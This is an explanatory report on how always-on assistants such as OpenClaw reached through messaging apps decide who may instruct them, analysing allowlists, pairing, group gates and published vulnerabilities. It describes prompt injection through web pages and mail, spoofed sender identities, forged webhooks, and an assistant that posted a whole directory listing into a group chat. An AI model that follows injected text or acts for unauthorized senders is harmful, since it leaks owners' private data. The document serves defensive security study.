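# Trust and routing in always-on personal AI assistants reached through messaging apps

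## How an always-on assistant turns a message into an action

An always-on personal assistant is a program that runs continuously on its owner's computer or a rented server. It connects a large language model to the owner's files, accounts and software tools, and takes requests through ordinary messaging apps. The owner can ask it from a phone to find a receipt, move a meeting or run a script on the machine at home, then read the answer in the same chat. The most prominent example is OpenClaw, an open-source project that the developer Peter Steinberger started in 2025. Its documentation and security advisories are public.

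A chatbot also reads and answers messages, but it mostly waits for its user. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* describes a long-running service that can check an inbox each morning and continue longer tasks while the owner is away. The assistant also keeps notes on disk for use in later conversations, and it holds the owner's credentials, so it can read her mail or work in a browser where she is already logged in. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes these agents from chatbots by their tools, persistent memory and access to the operating system.

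Unlike a chatbot account, which normally has one user, an always-on assistant can also receive messages from anyone who has its phone number or is in a group chat with it. OpenClaw's *Personal assistant setup*, as of May 2026, recommends a second phone number for the assistant, because if an owner links her everyday WhatsApp account, every message anyone sends her becomes input for the agent.

### OpenClaw and its alternatives

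Steinberger released the program as Clawdbot in November 2025. It became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) gives January 29 as the date it was renamed OpenClaw. More than 100,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub had bookmarked the project within weeks. In mid-February, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation.

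OpenClaw changes so quickly that undated statements about it are close to useless. The team counts 106 releases in the first 230 days. It then released nothing for nearly seven weeks, until v2026.8.1, which it also calls OpenClaw 2.0, in August 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports contributions from 933 developers and more than 16,000 merged code changes, which the team estimates was about half of all the changes the project had ever merged. The release simplified installation, rebuilt the browser interface and added sessions that several people can share. By October the project had reached v2026.10.1.

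InfoQ names Hermes Agent as the alternative closest in design to OpenClaw, since it is open source, has persistent memory and can be reached through several messaging platforms. ChatGPT Agent and Grok Bot do comparable work on their vendors' servers. Other products wrap OpenClaw. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes five of these, including Tencent's QClaw, which users control through WeChat, and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw, which runs in the cloud. The choice between self-hosting and a vendor's service largely determines who must configure security correctly, which with OpenClaw is the owner.

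### The path of one message

Dana, a hypothetical owner, runs her assistant on a computer at home. It has access to her mail, calendar and files, and to a shell, a text interface that lets programs run commands on the computer. She messages it on WhatsApp and Telegram, and her brother Sam is allowed to message it on WhatsApp. It is also in her club's group chat, whose members she barely knows. Sam and the club members are non-owners, meaning people other than Dana whose messages reach the assistant, whether or not they are allowed to instruct it.

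One evening Dana asks the assistant on WhatsApp to find the receipt for the tablet she bought their father and send it to Sam.

1. WhatsApp delivers the message to a channel adapter, the code that connects one messaging service (a channel) to the rest of the system. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the adapter converts whatever arrives into one common format with a sender, a body, attachments and some data about the channel. It transcribes voice notes at this stage. Everything downstream relies on the sender field that the adapter fills in.

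2. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist, a list of the people or groups from which the assistant accepts messages. Dana's number is on it, so the message passes. A stranger would stop here, or would have to wait for Dana's approval. In a group there is usually a further condition, the mention gate: the assistant acts only on messages that address it by name or by reply.

3. The adapter computes a session key from the channel and the sender or group. The key is a label that decides which session the message joins, a session being one continuing conversation with its own transcript. The message then goes to the gateway, the long-running program at the centre of the system, which receives messages from all channels and runs the agent. As OpenClaw's *Messages* describes the flow, the gateway removes duplicates, waits briefly in case more text follows, and queues the message if a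 run is already active.

4. The gateway assembles the context, which is everything the model will see. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, as of October 2026, lists a base prompt, instructions for the installed skills (add-on packages that teach the agent particular tasks), files from the agent's workspace and any settings for this run. The transcript of the session comes with them. Dana's new message is a small part of a long text.

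5. The gateway sends this text to the language model. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, with the name of the tool and the arguments for it. Here it asks for a search of Dana's mail.

6. The software checks that the arguments have the right form, runs the tool and gives the result back to the model, which may then ask for another. Dana's request needs at least two: one to find the receipt, one to send it. The check on form concerns things like whether a number is a number. It has no bearing on whether the person who asked is entitled to the result.

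7. When the model has finished, the gateway puts together the reply, cuts it to the length that WhatsApp allows and sends it. The exchange stays in the transcript, so Dana's next message in this session will arrive with the receipt already in context.

The fifth and sixth steps can repeat many times. As of October 2026, the default time limit for one attempt by a model is 48 hours, so a single WhatsApp message can start a job that lasts for days. The gateway runs only one job per session at a time, so two runs can't write to the same transcript at once.

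Published descriptions differ slightly on where the checks sit. Suwansathit and colleagues place the sender check and the session key in the adapters, while Wang, Gao and colleagues assign access control to a separate routing layer. Both put access control before the model call, and that order matters more for trust than the location does. By the time the model reads Dana's request, other code has already decided to let it through.

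### Three decisions along the way

On this path, the allowlist and the mention gate determine who may instruct the assistant. The session key determines most of the context the model sees because it selects the transcript, but workspace files and long-term memory (the notes on disk) also contribute. The tool policy sets which tools are available in a given run, and sometimes a sandbox, a restricted environment, limits what those tools can reach on the machine. TechSpot notes that sandboxing was still off by default in v2026.8.1.

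OpenClaw's *Security trust model* recommends a similar order: identity first, then scope, and the model last. Scope here covers where the assistant may act and which tools it may use there. The developers put the model last because they assume somebody will manage to manipulate it, and they want the earlier decisions to limit the damage.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose Sam messages the assistant and the gateway gives him his own session. Sam's run then starts without Dana's private chat in the model's context. But the session key does not restrict the tools available in Sam's run, and OpenClaw explicitly warns against treating the key as authorization. As of October 2026, an agent outside a sandbox can by default use its session tools to search and read the transcripts of every other session on the gateway, so a tool call during Sam's run could bring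 Dana's chat into the context.

Security advisories give some evidence of where along this path things go wrong. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The gateway's network interface accounted for 121 and the handling of incoming channel messages for 119, together just over half. The text that the model reads accounted for only 11, but this doesn't show that the model is safe, because advisories record faults that someone can fix in code. As of October 2026, the project says it takes no action on reports of manipulated models unless the attack also gets around a policy, a login or a sandbox. If maintainers and reporters followed a similar rule when these advisories were filed, the low figure partly reflects what people thought worth filing.

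Tests on running systems also suggest that the software around the model matters a good deal. Wang, Gao and colleagues built 205 test attacks and ran them against OpenClaw and the five products derived from it. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, attacks that tried to spread from one machine to others succeeded in 8.33% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on KimiClaw. Those percentages would match one and eight successes in twelve cases, so the size of the gap deserves little weight. Its direction is harder to dismiss because the model was the same. Results also differed widely when different models ran on the same framework, so the choice of model matters too.

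### Ambient access, confused deputies and prompt injection

The mail search in Dana's example ran with Dana's login, and would have done so no matter who had asked. This is called ambient access, which means standing access to files, accounts and tools that any admitted request can use without a permission of its own. In many office systems, by contrast, each employee's request carries that employee's account, and the server checks the account before it opens a file. According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority of those tools.

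Ambient access is convenient, and it does no harm while only its owner makes requests. It becomes a problem when a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Such a program is called a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. He described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler could write to it because of the permission it had been given for a different purpose, and nothing in the request identified which purpose the write served.

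Hardy's remedy was to send the permission with the request. If the user has to supply the right to write to a file along with its name, the compiler can use that right for the user's output and its own right for the statistics. A user without the right to write to the billing file then can't get the compiler to overwrite it.

The same confusion can easily arise with Dana's receipt. The OpenClaw team's announcement of version 2.0 tells a similar story, in which a brother asks by iMessage which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the owner tells the assistant to find the answer in her email and send it to him. There, the owner decides that her brother should have the answer. If Sam instead writes to Dana's assistant himself and asks for the receipt, the assistant can run the same search with the same login and send the same file. Dana would probably not mind that, but she would mind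 if Sam asked what her doctor had written last week, and the search tool would work equally well for that request.

OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway and treats everyone inside it as trusting one another. Group chats and multiple users are fine within that boundary. A defender of this design could argue that nothing here is confused, because admitting Sam gives him the authority, and Dana should run a second gateway with separate credentials if she doesn't want him to have it. That position is coherent and accurate about what the software can enforce. But Dana trusts her brother only partly, as most people trust each other. She is happy for him to check whether she is free on Sunday but doesn't want him in her mail, and the boundary can't separate the two because a person is either inside it or outside it. She needs either further restrictions inside the gateway or a second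 assistant that can access only her calendar.

The confused deputy problem is also harder to fix in a language model than in a compiler. Hardy's compiler went wrong at one identifiable point, where it opened a file whose name the user had supplied. An assistant chooses files, commands and recipients itself as it reads free text, and a sender can't attach a permission to a sentence on WhatsApp.

The last of the three problems, prompt injection, arises because the model reads a mixture of texts. Prompt injection is text in a message, page or document that the model follows as an instruction even though its author has no authority to instruct it. Wang, Ba and colleagues describe an indirect form, in which the attacker puts the instruction into a web page, an email, a retrieved document or the output of a tool, and the agent mistakes it for part of its task. For example, an assistant asked to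 summarize a page might find hidden text there telling it to disclose other things in its context.

Someone can attempt prompt injection without being on Dana's allowlist. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Your assistant, your machine, your risk*, reports that OpenClaw's own guidance describes the risk as present even when the assistant is private. In the path above, a stranger who emails Dana never goes through the sender check on WhatsApp, but the stranger's words still reach the model at the sixth step, in the results of a mail search that Dana asked for. Prompt injection is thus one way to confuse the deputy, and ambient access determines how much harm the confusion can do. Sam's question about the doctor shows another way. He asks openly, through a channel he is allowed to use, and the model may understand him perfectly. The OpenClaw developers think that most failures are of this simple kind,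 where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

Part of the problem existed before Dana shared her assistant, because strangers' mail already reached the model and the tools ran with her full access. Once she lets Sam in, his requests run with that access too. He has a real but limited claim on the assistant, so the right answer depends on what he asks for. He can also bring in other people's text, for instance by forwarding a document to be summarized. The club chat makes each of these problems worse. Any member who gets past the mention gate can put text before the model, Dana can't vouch for the people writing it, and the reply may show the whole group whatever the tools find. That kind of leak doesn't require a hostile member. In an early case from the project's documentation, which Padmanabhan retells, a user casually asked the assistant to list the files in a home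 directory, and it posted the entire listing into a group chat.

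## Deciding which senders may instruct the assistant

OpenClaw uses separate lists of accepted senders for direct messages and for groups. Sam can therefore be allowed to message Dana's assistant privately but not to use it in the club chat.

### Four policies for direct messages

In OpenClaw, each channel that carries direct messages has one of four policies, according to *Access control and allowlists* as of September 2026. Under the default policy, pairing, an unknown sender receives a short code, and the gateway ignores the sender's messages until the owner approves. Under the allowlist policy, the gateway blocks unknown senders without sending a code. The open policy lets anyone write, and under the disabled policy the gateway ignores every direct message, including the owner's.

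Suppose Dana has put her own number on the WhatsApp allowlist, Sam has never written to the assistant, and a club member has found the assistant's number.

| Policy | Dana | Sam | Club member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Gets an answer | Gets a code, then answers once Dana approves | Gets a code, which expires if Dana does nothing |
| Allowlist | Gets an answer | Gets no reply until Dana adds his number | Gets no reply |
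| Open | Gets an answer | Gets an answer | Gets an answer |
| Disabled | Gets no reply | Gets no reply | Gets no reply |

The open policy admits everyone only if Dana also adds an asterisk, which stands for everyone, to the channel's allowlist. If her list contains only particular people, the gateway still admits only those people. This is safer than letting a half-finished change open the assistant to everyone.

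For a personal assistant, the realistic choice is between pairing and a fixed allowlist. With an allowlist, a stranger who messages the assistant gets no reply and learns nothing, but Dana has to know Sam's identifier in advance. On WhatsApp, the identifier is his phone number. On Telegram, as of October 2026, the list accepts only numeric user IDs, and few people know even their own. Pairing avoids the lookup because Sam's first message supplies the identifier, but strangers get a reply and Dana has to judge each request.

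### What happens during pairing

The pairing code has eight uppercase characters and omits 0, O, 1 and I, which people easily confuse. It expires after one hour, according to OpenClaw's *Pairing* as of November 2026. The bot sends a code only when it creates a new request, roughly once an hour for each sender, so a stranger can't trigger a reply with every message.

Dana can approve the request on the command line by typing the channel and the code. She can also open a queue of pending requests in the browser interface, check the sender's ID and other details, and click to approve. The command line has a small advantage because, if Sam reads her the code over the phone, she knows the request came from an account whose messages he can read. If she approves from the queue without asking him for the code, she has to rely on recognizing the ID. A display name is even weaker evidence because people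 can change it.

She can also dismiss a request, but this doesn't block the sender, who can ask again later.

The gateway stores pending requests and approved senders in a database on its own machine. Each approval covers one channel and one account, so approving Sam on WhatsApp doesn't admit him on Telegram. Dana can approve him on each channel or define an access group, a named list of senders that several channels can share. OpenClaw tells owners to treat the database as sensitive. A program that can write to it could admit a sender without Dana's approval.

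The gateway also limits pending requests to three and ignores any more until one expires or is approved. This protects Dana from a flood of requests, but three strangers who write at the right time can keep Sam from getting a code for up to an hour. The September page sets the limit per channel, while the later page sets it per channel account, which matters to anyone who runs several accounts on one service. The later wording matches a fix in version 2026.3.31. Before then, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wwfp-w96m-c6x8* (2026), all accounts on a channel shared the three places, so requests to one account could block pairing on another.

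The first approval on a new installation needs more care than later ones because it can also make the sender the command owner, a separate role in OpenClaw. The command owner can update the program, restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve the agent's requests to run commands. If nobody holds the role, approving a sender's request from the command line assigns it automatically, while the browser interface offers it as an explicit option. Adding a number to the allowlist by hand does not assign the role. So if Dana added her own number that way, skipped the setup step that names an owner, and then approved Sam from the command line, Sam would become command owner of her assistant. Once somebody holds the role, later approvals grant only direct-message access.

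### Groups, members and mentions

According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, as of October 2026, a group message must pass the group policy check, then the group allowlists, then the mention gate.

The group policy can be `disabled`, `open` or `allowlist`. Under `disabled`, the gateway drops every group message. Under `open`, it skips the allowlists and goes straight to the mention gate. Under `allowlist`, the default, it next checks both the group and the person. On WhatsApp, for example, one setting lists the groups the assistant accepts and another, `groupAllowFrom`, lists the people who may start a run inside them. If the owner has listed nothing, the gateway blocks group messages. If a channel's configuration is missing, the gateway falls back to the `allowlist` policy.

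The mention gate comes last. If a message passes the lists but doesn't address the assistant, the gateway keeps it as context for a later run instead of starting one. Replying to the assistant counts as a mention on Discord, Slack and Telegram, among others, and quoting it counts on WhatsApp. On Slack, Mattermost and Tlon, posting in a thread the assistant has already joined also counts, so later messages in the thread can start runs without another mention. Owners can turn off the thread rule on all three channels. If an owner hasn't set trigger words, the gateway derives them from the agent's name and emoji, so an assistant that shares a group member's name may respond when people mention that member.

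Suppose Sam joins the club too. Dana lists the club chat as an accepted group and puts only her own number in `groupAllowFrom`.

- Under the allowlist policy, Dana gets an answer when she mentions the assistant. Sam and the other members don't, whether they mention it or not.
- Under the open policy, any of them gets an answer by mentioning it.
- Under the disabled policy, nobody in the group gets an answer, Dana included.

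The order of the checks matters when someone replies to one of the assistant's messages. On some channels the reply counts as a mention, but a club member who replies has already failed the sender check. According to OpenClaw, such a reply doesn't bypass `groupAllowFrom`.

A mention gate does little to keep anyone out, because any member can type the assistant's name. It does prevent many accidents by stopping the assistant from reacting to conversation that isn't meant for it. Under the open policy, it is the only check left. OpenClaw's guidance is that this is normal for a private room whose members the owner trusts, such as a family or a team, but that owners should keep sender lists or mention gates wherever strangers can join or post. I read that advice as favouring the sender list for a club whose members Dana barely knows.

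### Why private approval should not carry into groups

When Dana approves Sam for direct messages, she accepts that he will see the answers to his own questions. If he asks a question in the club chat, everyone there sees the answer, including people Dana never considered when she approved him. OpenClaw therefore limits a pairing approval to direct messages. An April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Groups* lists as a common confusion the belief that the approval also covers groups.

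Early versions of the code had the same flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-26328* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes it on iMessage. With the group policy set to allowlist, the gateway should have accepted only senders the owner had listed for groups, but before version 2026.2.14 it also accepted anyone in the pairing store. If Dana had paired with Sam on iMessage, Sam could, without forging anything, use the assistant in a group where she had never authorized him.

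The repair in 2026.2.14 left the same flaw in other channels. OSV's *GHSA-wm8r-w8pf-2v6w* (2026) reports it for Signal in version 2026.2.25, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25407 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reports it in the same version for BlueBubbles, another way of connecting to iMessage. The flaw arose because individual channels assembled their own lists of permitted senders and could mix the two kinds of approval. For version 2026.2.26, the developers moved this work into shared code, removed the separate versions, and added automated checks meant to catch the mistake if someone reintroduced it. This is a better repair than patching each adapter, because a project with about twenty channels would otherwise have to implement the rule correctly about twenty times.

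The same mistake is rated 6.5 for iMessage, 4.3 for BlueBubbles and 3.7 for Signal on the usual ten-point severity scale, which is a wide range. The developers called the BlueBubbles case an inconsistency in authorization and said it gave nobody new power over the host machine. They have a point, because Sam could already make the same requests in private. But the iMessage and BlueBubbles scores include no loss of confidentiality, which seems too lenient when the assistant posts its answers to a group chat.

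By design, private access still carries over to groups in one case. On WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, iMessage and a few other channels, if the owner leaves `groupAllowFrom` unset, the gateway uses the direct-message allowlist from the configuration instead. This covers entries the owner typed in but not pairing approvals. So admitting Sam by pairing doesn't let him use the assistant in groups, but if Dana adds his number by hand and sets no group list, he can use it in any group she has accepted. To prevent this, she has to fill in `groupAllowFrom`.

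### Workspaces, other bots and empty lists

OpenClaw's *Security*, as of November 2026, notes that a few workspace channels instead trust everyone in the workspace by default, and gives ClickClack as an example. In August 2026, OpenClaw listed the default ClickClack allowlist as a single asterisk, covering both direct and channel messages. This is presumably because an administrator has already decided who may join the workspace. The default works for a small team that controls its own membership, but less well if the administrator adds contractors or guests for reasons unrelated to the assistant, because each of them can then instruct it without the owner's approval.

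Messages from other bots get stricter treatment. ClickClack rejects them by default. On Matrix, an open messaging network, the gateway ignores messages from other Matrix accounts it runs, according to OpenClaw's *Matrix access control*. An owner can accept all of these messages, or accept direct messages and only those room messages that mention the assistant. One reason for caution is that two assistants can answer each other indefinitely, so OpenClaw applies loop protection to the bot messages it accepts. Another is that a bot can pass on text from people the owner never admitted.

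The Matrix rule applies only to accounts configured on the same installation, because Matrix doesn't mark accounts as bots and the gateway has no other way to recognize them. If a club member runs their own assistant on Matrix, Dana's gateway would treat it as an ordinary sender and apply the ordinary lists.

Asterisks and empty lists mean different things in different settings. An asterisk in a direct-message allowlist admits everyone, but in the list of WhatsApp groups it admits every group, and another setting determines which members are accepted. An empty group allowlist blocks group messages. However, OpenClaw warns that an empty channel allowlist leaves slash commands (short typed instructions that control the assistant itself) effectively open on that channel unless the owner has configured a separate command list.

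The developers have made mistakes of this kind too. GitLab's collection of advisories includes one for the optional Twitch plugin, whose documentation described `allowFrom` as a strict list of permitted users. When the owner had set no roles, the code let in any Twitch user who could mention the bot, whether or not they were on the list. Another advisory covers the optional voice-call plugin, which connected unapproved and even anonymous callers to the agent when the owner had chosen the allowlist or pairing policy. Both faults affected only people who had installed those plugins, but they are a reason to send a test message from an account that should be blocked, since a correct configuration file doesn't prove that the adapter enforces it.

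### How Hermes Agent and Claude Code admit senders

Hermes Agent, the open-source alternative from Nous Research, has a similar default. As of August 2026, its gateway refuses anyone who is neither on an allowlist nor paired, according to Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway*. Owners can set an allowlist for each platform or for the whole gateway. Pairing codes expire after an hour, as in OpenClaw, and the owner approves them on the command line. A single setting admits all users, but Nous Research advises against using it for any bot that can run commands on the machine.

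Hermes sends a pairing code to unknown senders on other platforms, but ignores unknown email senders unless the owner turns on email pairing. This seems sensible, because Hermes would otherwise reply to newsletters and spam with pairing codes.

Hermes also distinguishes administrators from regular users, and it keeps separate administrator lists for direct messages and groups. Being an administrator in direct messages gives a user no extra rights in a group, the same separation that OpenClaw had to repair. But administrator status currently affects only slash commands, so a regular user can still ask the agent for anything in ordinary language. If the owner leaves either list empty, every allowed user in that type of chat has full access.

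Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can receive chat messages through plugins called channels, which were a research preview in the documentation consulted here. Channels deliver messages into a running session, so the agent is reachable only while that session is open. Every approved plugin keeps a list of permitted senders and, according to Anthropic, silently drops messages from everyone else. On Telegram and Discord, the user builds this list through pairing, in which she messages the bot, receives a code, and approves it inside her Claude Code session. For Telegram, Anthropic then tells her to switch from pairing to the allowlist policy so that only her account can send messages. The iMessage plugin automatically accepts messages from the user's own addresses, and she adds other people by hand.

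That sequence would suit Dana as well. Pairing is most useful for the few minutes when she is adding someone she knows. If she leaves it on afterwards, it mostly sends codes to strangers. If she changes the policy on OpenClaw, she should add Sam's number to the configured list and check that he still gets an answer.

Anthropic's *Channels reference* tells developers to check the sender's identity rather than the room's, a rule that applies to any assistant in a group. If the code checks the room, every member of an accepted group can send text to the model. OpenClaw had a similar fault up to version 2026.2.22-2. As OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* explains, the gateway could compare its list of who may give commands with the conversation's identifier as well as the sender's. If an owner had entered a group's identifier, everyone in the group could give commands. On Signal, OpenClaw's `groupAllowFrom`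 still accepts a group's identifier as well as a person's. This is a documented feature, but owners need to know which kind of identifier they have entered.

A Claude Code channel can forward permission prompts, in which the agent asks whether it may run a command or edit a file, so that the user can answer from her phone. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through such a channel can approve or refuse those actions. If Dana added Sam to such a channel's list of allowed senders so that he could ask a question, he could also approve those actions on her behalf.

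Claude Tag, Anthropic's product for teams, works in Slack. According to Anthropic, anyone in a channel where the app is present can address it by default, though an administrator can restrict it to people in the company's Claude organization. Like ClickClack's default, this relies on membership that somebody else manages. With most of the personal assistants described above, the owner instead names the individuals who may give instructions, which takes more effort but suits a phone number that anyone can message.

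### What an admitted sender may ask for

None of these lists limits what an approved sender can request. According to OpenClaw's comparison with Hermes, based on the Hermes source code as of August 27, 2026, Hermes trusts all authorized callers within one adapter equally, and the tools available to them can include a shell. OpenClaw is a competitor, but Nous Research's own account of what regular users can do agrees with this description. OpenClaw's single trust boundary per gateway has much the same effect.

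An advisory on GitLab's list describes a flaw in how an assistant handled Slack messages. If the owner opened direct messages to everyone, any sender could also run privileged slash commands. The code treated everyone who was allowed to message the assistant as authorized to administer it, which the owner had not agreed to.

The gap is harder to see with ordinary requests because nothing malfunctions. Dana receives Sam's pairing request as a code and a phone number. She approves it because she knows her brother, but she doesn't know what he will ask next month. The gateway then passes on his messages because his number is on the list, whether he writes about Sunday or about her doctor.

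## Checking that a sender is who the channel says

The gateway identifies Sam by comparing one field of his message with an entry on Dana's list. If somebody else can get the same value into that field, the gateway treats that person as Sam. An allowlist's reliability therefore depends on how hard it is for someone else to send a message with a listed identifier, and on whether the message really came from the messaging service.

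### Fixed and changeable identifiers

A message usually carries several descriptions of its sender. On Telegram, these include a numeric user ID, an optional @username and a display name. Telegram assigns the user ID to the account, and the user can't change it. Only one account can hold a given @username at a time, but if its holder gives it up, someone else can claim it. The display name is the weakest of the three because anyone can quickly change theirs to match someone else's.

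Email addresses and phone numbers are less reliable than permanent account identifiers because they can be reassigned. An employee usually can't take a colleague's email address at will, but an administrator can give it to a successor, and phone companies reassign old numbers. OpenClaw's Google Chat adapter could match a sender by either a permanent account identifier or an email address, and GitLab lists an advisory warning that matching by email address weakens the check. The best identifier for an allowlist is one that the platform assigns to a single account and never gives to another.

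### Counting the faults

The broadest evidence on how OpenClaw's adapters handled identity also comes from the 470 advisories sorted by Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University. The researchers classified each advisory by the part of the software at fault and by the attacker's technique. For selected faults, they compared the code before and after the repair.

Channel input, the category with 119 advisories (25.3%), covers allowlists, session keys and the checks on whether a message came from the platform. In a smaller February collection of 190 advisories, the category had 35, or 18.4%. The close reading covers only those 35, although the paper at one point presents them as the total for the whole study. They divide as follows:

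- 13 let a sender get past an allowlist.
- 10 let the gateway accept incoming requests without properly checking their origin.
- 12 leaked credentials or passed crafted content to the agent.

The paper gives no such breakdown for the other 84, yet it attributes all 119 to one recurring cause, the use of sender fields that users can change. Its own breakdown doesn't support that, since at most 13 of the 35 had this cause. Even 13 may be too high, because the paper includes an iMessage advisory among them. GitLab describes that fault as the one in which private approvals carried over into groups, and nobody had to change a name to exploit it.

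These figures count flaws reported in one project, not how often attacks happen, so they depend on how many people were looking. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit, and more researchers joined later. The same mistake in five channels can also produce five advisories. The comparisons of old and new code are stronger evidence than the totals because they show exactly what the software accepted.

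### A copied name on Nextcloud Talk

Nextcloud Talk is a chat service that organizations can run on their own servers. Its messages carry a permanent account ID, `actor.id`, and a display name, `actor.name`. OpenClaw's adapter checked the owner's allowlist for the ID and, if the ID wasn't there, for the display name.

Suppose Dana had listed `sam`, the ID of her brother's account. A club member with an account on the same server could change their display name to `sam`. The first comparison would fail, but the second would succeed, so the gateway would let the message through. According to OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), this worked on the lists for both direct messages and rooms. The flaw affected an optional plugin up to version 2026.2.2, and the developers fixed it in 2026.2.6.

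The fix removed the second comparison. The function that checks the list no longer receives the display name, and any other code that still relies on a match by name now fails to compile.

The original developers added name matching on purpose. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the code had a label for matches by name, and an automated test confirmed that such matches worked. The developers apparently hadn't considered that a user could take somebody else's name.

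### Usernames on Telegram

Before the repair, OpenClaw told owners that the Telegram allowlist "accepts numeric IDs and usernames." The adapter checked the numeric ID first and then the username, ignoring capitalization and the leading @.

A stranger couldn't copy Sam's username while he held it. But if Dana had listed @sam and her brother later gave up the name, the next person to claim it would have gained access to her assistant without any change to her list. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) rates this flaw 6.9 on the current ten-point severity scale, compared with 9.3 for the Nextcloud Talk flaw. The gap seems reasonable, since an attacker on Telegram has to wait for a listed name to become free.

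In version 2026.2.14, the developers also removed comparison by name from the Telegram adapter, which now accepts only numeric IDs. They reversed the expected result of an existing automated test, which had required the gateway to accept a group message from a listed username and now requires the gateway to block it.

This repair alone would have locked out everyone owners had listed by username, so the developers added a migration step to the repair command `openclaw doctor --fix`. In the code of OpenClaw's *fix(doctor): resolve telegram allowFrom usernames*, the command collects the usernames from the direct-message and group lists, looks up each one's account through Telegram, and replaces the username with the account's numeric ID. The lookup requires a bot token, the credential that lets the program act as the Telegram bot. If a lookup fails, the command leaves the username in the file,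 where it no longer admits anyone.

The migration can add the wrong person to Dana's list, and no lookup can prevent this. Telegram can report who holds @sam today, but not whom Dana meant when she added the name. If someone else took over the username before she ran the command, the migration adds the new holder's ID, and that person keeps access even after giving up the name.

The command prints the first five replacements for each list and a count of the rest. Dana should compare the new IDs with the ones she expects. According to OpenClaw's *Telegram access control*, a person who isn't yet approved can read their own ID in the bot's pairing reply, and the owner can find it in the log entry for the request. For a while after the repair, OpenClaw's setup program still accepted usernames and looked up the IDs itself, but it now asks for numeric IDs only.

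### The same mistake in other channels

Discord had a variant of the problem. GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026) explains that the adapter simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could become the same text. The first fix, in version 2026.2.22, preferred numeric IDs when it could look them up but still supported names so that existing lists would keep working, according to PT Security's *PT-2026-25425* (2026).

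OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in (#24907)* sets a stricter default, under which `allowFrom` matches senders only by ID. An owner who wants to match people by name on Discord has to turn on a setting called `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`. The setting's name serves as a warning and makes the choice easy to spot in a configuration file.

Groups and rooms need fixed identifiers as well. GitLab's *GHSA-5f7h-p83x-5vc2* (2026), since withdrawn as a duplicate of another advisory, describes a Nextcloud Talk list that matched rooms by name instead of by permanent token. If Dana had approved a room called "Family", another room with a matching name could have passed the check. OpenClaw's *fix(routing): require ids for slack and msteams allowlists* made permanent IDs the default for Slack channels and Microsoft Teams teams too.

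Yet display names caused trouble again a few months later. In June 2026, IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* reported that the flaw first found in Telegram had persisted in Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* adds Matrix and Zalo, a Vietnamese messaging app. The security engineer Philip Garabandic had used an AI tool to search OpenClaw's earlier vulnerabilities for recurring patterns, so the published fixes helped show where the same mistake remained.

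OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* lists 2026.5.3 as the first stable version with the Slack repair. That repair came almost three months after the Telegram one. The same version fixed the Zalo flaw (OSV's *CVE-2026-53857*, 2026), and 2026.5.7 fixed the Discord flaw (OSV's *CVE-2026-53849*, 2026). OSV rates both the Zalo and Discord flaws 8.6. According to the Slack advisory, the practical impact depends on the owner's configuration, so the flaw may not have exposed every installation.

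### Forged messages

Comparing the right field doesn't help if an attacker can forge the whole message, including the sender ID. How easy it is to forge a message depends partly on how messages reach the gateway. With polling, the gateway asks Telegram for new messages. With a webhook, Telegram sends each message to a web address on the gateway. If that address is reachable from the internet, anyone who finds it can send a request that looks like it came from Telegram.

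A signature lets the gateway tell the platform's requests from forged ones. In the common form, HMAC, the platform and the gateway share a secret. The platform computes a short code from the message and the secret, and sends the code with the message. The gateway repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. Someone who doesn't know the secret can't produce the right code, and changing any part of the message makes the code wrong. Telegram uses a simpler method, sending the secret itself with each request. This shows that the sender knows the secret but doesn't tie it to the content of the message.

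GitLab's *GHSA-fhvm-j76f-qmjv* (2026) describes how an attacker could forge messages to a gateway that used Telegram webhooks without a secret. If a forged message had Dana's numeric ID in the sender field, the allowlist would accept it, and the attacker might then be able to run privileged commands. A numeric ID can't change, but Dana has no reason to keep hers secret as she would a password.

Telegram's webhook mode is off by default, so this flaw affected only owners who had enabled it. Some of them may have been exposed even after setting a secret, because GitLab lists another flaw that could make the gateway miss a secret set for an individual account.

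Other channels skipped the check for different reasons:

- The optional voice-call plugin accepted unsigned requests from Telnyx, a telephone service, if the owner hadn't configured the public key for checking them.
- For Twilio, another telephone service, a setting that made the plugin work with the free version of the tunnelling service ngrok let unauthenticated requests through. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the documentation called the setting "less secure," which understates what it did.
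- The BlueBubbles adapter for iMessage trusted any request that came from the gateway's own machine. Many owners put a reverse proxy, a program that receives internet traffic and passes it on, on that machine. Requests from strangers then appeared to be local, and the adapter accepted them without the password.

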